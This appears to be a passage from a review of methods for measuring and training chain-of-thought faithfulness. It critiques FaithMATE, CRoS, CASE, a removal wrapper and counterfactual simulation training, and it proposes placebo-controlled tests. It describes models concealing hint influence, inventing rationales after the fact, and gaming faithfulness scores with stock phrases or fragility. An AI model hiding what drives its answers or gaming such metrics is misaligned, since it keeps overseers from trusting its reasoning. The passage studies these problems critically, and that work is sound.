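| Edited knowledge, as in Causal Diagnosticity | The metric ranks the explanation that fits the edited model above one that doesn't | The edit changed what the model relies on, and constructed explanations resemble real ones |
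| Expert labels, as in *FaithCoT-Bench* | The metric agrees with trained readers about ordinary CoTs | Unfaithful reasoning leaves visible signs, and knowing whether the answer is right doesn't sway the readers |
| Expert labels split by correctness, as in *Two Regimes* | The agreement isn't just detection of wrong answers | The same as for expert labels, with enough cases in each group |
| Unacknowledged hints | The metric detects an influence that the CoT leaves out | The hint caused the switch, and the faithful and unfaithful cases are equally hard |
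| Justifications written on instruction | The metric recognises reasoning written to fit a given answer | Such text resembles rationalisation that nobody asked for |
| Agreement with an existing metric, as in Jia and colleagues' comparison of two models | The two metrics rank models in the same order | The existing metric is valid, and the two don't share a confound |

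## Testing whether training makes reasoning more faithful

Even a well-validated metric can mislead once a developer trains a model to raise it, because researchers validated it on CoTs that had not been optimised for it. In the version of the museum case where the friend paid 12 euros, the model answers "12 euros" without mentioning the friend, so it fails a hint test. After training, it might still follow the friend but say so, or it might ignore the friend and use the notice. Or it might add "taking the whole question into account" to every CoT, which a careless judge might accept as an acknowledgement.

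All three changes can raise the hint score, but they aren't equally useful. A model that admits to following the friend reports its reasoning more honestly. If the model instead ignores the friend, the visitor gets a better answer, but the model's reports may be no more reliable than before. Adding the stock phrase improves neither the answer nor the reports.

Researchers faced a similar problem with summaries, so they measured effective faithfulness by comparing summarization systems with controls that copied as much from the source. Tests of reasoning also need controls, but training can change much more than the amount of copying.

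### Training on one metric and scoring on the others

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested what happens to other metrics when training raises one of them. Their procedure, FaithMATE, has four steps:

1. Have the model write 40 CoTs for each training question.
2. Score them with one metric, and keep the highest- and lowest-scoring CoTs.
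3. Train the model either to reproduce the highest-scoring CoTs (supervised fine-tuning) or to favour them over the lowest-scoring ones (direct preference optimisation, DPO).
4. Score the trained model on that metric and on the others.

*Gain transfer* is the change in one metric after training on another:

Gain transfer from metric A to metric B = score on B after training on A − score on B before training

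For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.225 on Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test. Fine-tuning it on chains of thought that did well on the filler test raised its score to 0.262, a gain transfer of 0.037.

The study used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, science questions from OpenBookQA, and logic questions from LogiQA. The researchers trained the models on the four corruption tests and the unlearning test. They used CC-SHAP only for scoring, because it takes about five minutes per chain of thought.

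On OpenBookQA, training directly on the unlearning score raised it by 0.048 on average. Training on filler tokens raised it by 0.040, or 83% as much, while training on added mistakes raised it by only 0.010. Filler tokens would be a very useful substitute if this result held up, because the filler test takes about 0.04 seconds per CoT and the unlearning test takes 20 minutes. But the results varied widely across the six training runs. Compared with training directly on the unlearning score, training on filler tokens raised that score only 21% as much for Llama with DPO, but more than three times as much for Gemma with fine-tuning.

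Something other than the chosen metric may therefore be producing part of the gain. The published OpenBookQA results allow a rough check:

| Metric | Average gain from training on it | Average gain from training on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | +0.018 | +0.018 |
| Early answering | +0.029 | +0.024 |
| Unlearning | +0.048 | +0.026 |
| Adding mistakes | +0.036 | +0.001 |
| Paraphrasing | +0.009 | −0.011 |

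The filler score rose just as much when it wasn't used in training. Perhaps the five metrics all measure some real component of faithfulness, which improves with training on any of them. Or perhaps any further training on this task would raise the filler score, even training on CoTs picked at random. Sun and colleagues compare each trained model only with the untrained one, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

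The accuracy figures are a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run, by an average of 7.8 points with fine-tuning and 6.3 with DPO, and one Qwen model went from 79% to 99%. The corruption scores measure how much the probability of the model's answer drops, and a more confident model starts from a higher probability, so a larger drop is possible. On LogiQA, average accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so changes in accuracy are a less likely explanation there.

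The faithfulness gains were also small. Across all the metrics, they averaged 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with fine-tuning, on scales at least one unit wide. Sun and colleagues published confidence intervals for two cases, and most of those intervals excluded zero. But they calculated the intervals by resampling the test questions, which doesn't account for variation between training runs.

Training on one metric sometimes lowered the score on another. After training on added mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 runs, including all six on OpenBookQA. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two metrics conflict because a model scores well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same when the CoT changes, but scores well on the other corruption tests if its answer changes too.

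A further experiment supports this, but it also suggests that some of the gains may have come from the model's answers becoming easier to disturb. The researchers took two copies of Llama, one trained on early answering and one on filler tokens, and added their weight changes together. The early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, far above what either copy had reached alone. However, the paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal value of zero. A model with easily disturbed answers would change them more often when the CoT was deleted, and also when it was harmlessly reworded.

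Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning score is the more reliable training target. Training on it raised the text-based scores in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), while training on text-based metrics raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 (83%). However, they left out one unlearning run on LogiQA because it did so badly on the text-based metrics, and they kept the matching runs for the other training targets. Including that run lowers the 85% to 80% (48 of 60). Training on the unlearning score still raised the four corruption scores somewhat more often, in 75% of comparisons, compared with 67% after training on one of the other corruption tests.

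The researchers also read some of the CoTs whose scores had changed most. One question was which of four wheels would stop a car quickest. Before training, Qwen argued for dry brake pads, which weren't an option, and then chose wet ones. After training, it wrote that wet pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent, and chose wet pads again. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Sun and colleagues count this as an improvement because the reasoning now matches the answer, but a model that had only become better at inventing reasons for its answer would have written much the same thing.

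In another case, the adding-mistakes score went from 0.01 to 0.99 after training did little more than trim the CoT. All eight of the large gains that appeared only on that metric were of this kind, and these CoTs shrank from 899 to 730 characters on average. CoT length changed little overall, so trimming can't explain the general results, but it can greatly change an individual score.

Sun and colleagues say they measure how far the metrics agree under training and don't claim to verify them. When training on one metric raises another (gain transfer), both respond to the same change in the model, but that change could be greater confidence or fragility rather than greater faithfulness.

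### A method that can't fail the hint test

Luo and colleagues present a method that changes no weights. Their *removal wrapper* works on the question:

1. An auxiliary model lists the separate pieces of information in the question.
2. The target model answers and explains its answer.
3. The auxiliary model deletes every piece of information that the explanation didn't credit.
4. The target model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user sees only this second response.

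In the museum case, if the first explanation doesn't mention the friend, the wrapper deletes the friend's remark and queries the model again, so the remark cannot influence the answer the visitor sees.

Luo and colleagues prove that the hint score is always 1 with the wrapper. The score covers only answers that the hint changed. If an explanation doesn't credit the hint, the wrapper must have deleted the hint, so the model saw only the original question and gave its original answer. That case isn't counted, because the hint didn't change the answer. Every counted case therefore credits the hint.

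The proof assumes that the model always answers the same question in the same way, that the auxiliary model correctly recognises when an explanation credits the hint, that the hint still changes at least one answer, and that the edit removes only the hint.

A score that can't come out any other way is no evidence that the model has become more forthcoming. Here is how it could rise for a model that answers 1,000 questions:

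| | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the hint changed | 100 | 20 |
| Changed, and the explanation credits the hint | 20 | 20 |
| Changed, and the explanation doesn't credit it | 80 | 0 |
| Hint score | 20% | 100% |
| Share of all answers the hint changed | 10% | 2% |

The model credits the hint in the same 20 cases as before, but the score rises fivefold because the hint no longer affects the other 80, so those cases are no longer counted. Comparing only the 20 questions where the hint changed the answer both with and without the wrapper shows no improvement, because the model credited the hint every time in both conditions.

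Luo and colleagues ran an experiment to confirm the score of 1, but it adds little evidence because Qwen3.5-27B both edited the questions and judged the explanations. If Qwen3.5-27B wrongly classifies an explanation as crediting the hint, the wrapper leaves the hint in place, and the same error then raises the tested model's score.

The model's behaviour does change. The hint no longer affects eighty answers that it had previously changed without being mentioned in the reasoning. For many users, this matters more than having the hint disclosed. An employer, for example, would rather have a hiring tool that ignores gender than one that reports using it.

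The correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations credited also rose, from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Much of this increase is also built in, because there were only two pieces of information, the hint and the question, and the wrapper deletes the hint whenever the explanation leaves it out. Normalised Simulatability Gain rose from −8% to 21% for Qwen and from −19% to 13% for Gemma. This is better evidence, since nothing guarantees that an observer will predict the answers correctly, but both intervals reach down to zero.

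Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion reduced the hint score almost to zero but raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.48 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.57 for Gemma. A researcher who used only one of these measures would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used only the other.

The wrapper had less effect on questions not designed around a hint. Luo and colleagues tested it on 100 questions that mix demographic details with ordinary ones to bring out social stereotypes. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but only from 0.78 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the intervals overlapped. Qwen3.5-9B's explanations cited different details as influences each time it answered the same question, so the wrapper removed some hidden influences and created about as many new ones.

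Using a model's first explanation to decide what matters is also risky. If that explanation omitted that the visitor's child is nine, the wrapper would delete the child's age, and the second answer might include a charge for the child.

### Training a model to explain what would change its answer

Simulatability can also be a training target. Counterfactual simulation training (Hase and Potts, 2026) teaches a model to write CoTs that let a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answers to altered questions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) reports that the method gained 35 points on questions with planted hints but only 2 points on general benchmark questions.

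A planted hint is an easy case because there is one known influence and one known effect. A model could do well on this test by learning to check for suggestions and mention them when they matter, without getting better at explaining the rest of its behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for training data with more varied causes. They ran models on real user conversations, had an investigator model pick out surprising responses, and then edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B made a mistake about a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the right range is 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs apparently caused the mistake, because it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

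Each edit also provides a yes-or-no question to ask the model, such as whether its description would change if the inputs had different names. Rerunning the model gives the right answer, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of two Qwen models on roughly 40,000 of these questions.

The training also improved the model's predictions about planted hints, which the training data had not targeted. When users had added their own opinion to a moral dilemma, the untrained Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change for 82% of the verdicts that the opinion had changed and only 9% of those it hadn't. The improvement was smaller with hints on exam questions, where the trained model still predicted a change for 53% of the answers that the hint hadn't changed.

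Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write open-ended explanations, which would help a user more than a yes or no. On planted hints, the larger model's accuracy at deciding whether the hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On new cases from real conversations, the trained explanations helped weak simulators predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

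This makes sense if a weak simulator predicts the model's behavior poorly without an explanation. A specific claim, even an unreliable one, may then lead to better predictions than guessing. A strong simulator can already infer a good deal from the conversation, so relying on a false claim can reduce its accuracy more. A team that tested the explanations only on a weak simulator would have reported a success.

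One control in this study, which tests whether a trained model's predictions about itself draw on access to its own workings, deserves wider use. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on equal amounts of data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Training improved the models' predictions about themselves, but the researchers found no evidence that it did so by giving them access to their own workings.

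### What CASE and CRoS measured

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines training with a change to how the model produces its answer. The model learns to give the answer that the CoT supports, from examples that include wrong CoTs, correct CoTs paired with misleading questions, and correct CoTs with the question removed. When the model then writes its answer, an attention mask blocks its access to the question but not to the CoT or the answer options.

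CASE was evaluated with four measures: filler tokens, early answering, and two that replace part of the input. One of these replaces the chain of thought (CoT), which should often change the answer. The other keeps the CoT but replaces the question, which should rarely change it. On the geometric mean of the four scores, CASE came first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, beating the best rival by 37% on average, with almost the same accuracy.

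They also tested each part alone. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

| Version | Filler tokens | Early answering | Answer changes with the question (lower is better) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Masking only | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
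| Both | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the mask, which was almost certain to improve these metrics. If the model can't see the question and the experimenter replaces its CoT with dots, it has little information except the answer options. A random guess among four options would differ from the original answer about 75% of the time. Likewise, replacing a question that the model can't see should rarely change its answer.

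Wang and colleagues present transfer between datasets as further evidence, but the mask is still applied when the model is tested on a new dataset, so the mask alone could explain the scores. Llama scored 0.614 on ARC-Easy with the mask after training on a different dataset, StrategyQA, and 0.627 with the same mask and no training.

The combined score also hides a setback on StrategyQA, where the mask has to leave visible the true-or-false statement that the model is judging. Replacing the question changed Llama's answer more often with CASE (48%) than without it (38%), as it did for Qwen3-8B (37% against 20%). CASE still had the highest combined score for both models, largely because it roughly doubled their early-answering scores.

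The mask is still useful because it closes a route from the question to the answer, which a change of wording wouldn't do. But as with Jia and colleagues' attention masking, the model's internal representation of the CoT can carry information that the words don't express, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that masking gave better accuracy than deleting the question and letting the model answer from the CoT's text alone. The extra accuracy may well come from information that a reader of the CoT can't see.

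*CRoS* takes its name from a reward based on scrambled CoTs. Its researchers object that deleting steps or inserting errors changes the information in a CoT as well as its reasoning, and that models rewarded on such tests learn to write less informative CoTs and to correct themselves less. Their reward keeps every step but shuffles the order:

Reward signal = log-probability of the answer after the original CoT − average log-probability after shuffled CoTs

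If the log-probability is −0.1 with the original order and averages −0.9 after shuffling, the signal is the difference, 0.8. Only correct answers receive the bonus, which depends on how they rank against other correct answers to the same question. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates the probabilities.

This signal measures faithfulness only roughly. In the museum CoT, the adults' total and the children's free entry could swap places without affecting anything, so a perfectly faithful CoT could earn only a small bonus. The signal also depends on how the frozen copy of the original model uses the text, and the trained model may use it differently.

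The evaluation is more convincing than the reward because it doesn't depend on shuffling. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on logic puzzles and number games, then gave it a hint test not used in training. The test used four kinds of hint on 27 datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the CoTs. The trained model acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that changed its answers, compared with 20.2% for the best rival method.

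One comparison model was trained in the same way but without the faithfulness bonus, which helps to rule out a general effect of training. On five unseen datasets, that model's accuracy was 41.8%, compared with 46.8% for the model trained with CRoS. A faithfulness reward based on early answering lowered accuracy to 34.2%, below the untrained model's 37.0%.

This result is still hard to interpret because each model was scored only on the answers it changed after seeing a hint, and those sets of answers may differ in size and difficulty. If the CRoS model had learned to resist subtle hints and followed only blatant ones, its score could have risen without the model becoming any more likely to mention a given hint.

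### A test protocol

These cases suggest a procedure for testing any method that claims to make reasoning more faithful:

1. Before training, set aside at least one metric that works differently from the training signal, along with hint types that appear nowhere in the training data. A model trained on a corruption test should face a hint test, and vice versa. Report every metric separately, because an average can hide one that got worse.
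2. Use a judge that took no part in selecting training examples, giving rewards, or editing prompts. Check it against human labels on CoTs from both the original and the trained model. If the metric is simulatability, use both weak and strong simulators.
3. Train a placebo model on the same questions for the same number of steps, but choose its examples without regard to the faithfulness metric.
4. Compare accuracy and CoT length before and after training. If either has changed, repeat the comparison on questions that both models answer correctly and on CoTs of similar length.
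5. Report how many answers the hint changed as well as how many CoTs acknowledged it.

The placebo has to suit the method. For FaithMATE, it would be a model trained on randomly chosen CoTs with the same length and accuracy as the selected ones. For CRoS, it would be a model trained with bonuses for randomly chosen correct answers. For the removal wrapper, it would be a wrapper that deletes the same number of details from each question but chooses them at random. A method that changes how the model answers, as CASE does, also needs a test of the untrained model with the same change.

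The method earns credit only for what it adds to the placebo:

Credited gain = (score after training − score before) − (placebo's score after training − score before)

If the method raises a hint score from 20% to 34% and the placebo raises it from 20% to 30%, only 4 of the 14 points are credited to the method. With one training run of each kind, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so the method and the placebo each need several runs. The results may also depend on when during training the evaluator measures them. In Chen and colleagues' study, outcome-based training improved hint scores at first and then stopped helping.

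Matching on accuracy keeps only the questions that both models answer correctly. These tend to be easier, and a model may not need its CoT on easy questions. Researchers should therefore report the matched comparison next to the full one. If the gain disappears after matching, the method may have taught the model the task without making its reasoning more faithful, or it may have improved faithfulness only on the hard questions that the matching removed.

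A hint test is most informative when it compares acknowledgement rates on the questions where the hint changed the answer both before and after training. In the worked example, the removal wrapper showed no gain on such questions. Suppose the hint changed 200 answers before training and 150 after, with 120 questions in common. If 24 of the 120 CoTs acknowledged the hint before training and 60 did after, the rate rose from 20% to 50%. Because the questions are the same, a change in which answers the hint affected can't explain the rise. If the count stayed near 24, training had little effect on acknowledgement for those questions, even if the overall score changed.

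Researchers can also try to keep a model's behaviour unchanged during training. Jia and colleagues' information-flow training came close to this on maths problems, because the model still followed wrong hints about as often as after ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues did it deliberately in one experiment by penalising the model when its ordinary responses drifted from the original model's. Those responses stayed almost unchanged, so the model was still describing nearly the same behaviour that the training data had recorded. The penalty didn't make the model any better at predicting its own behaviour.
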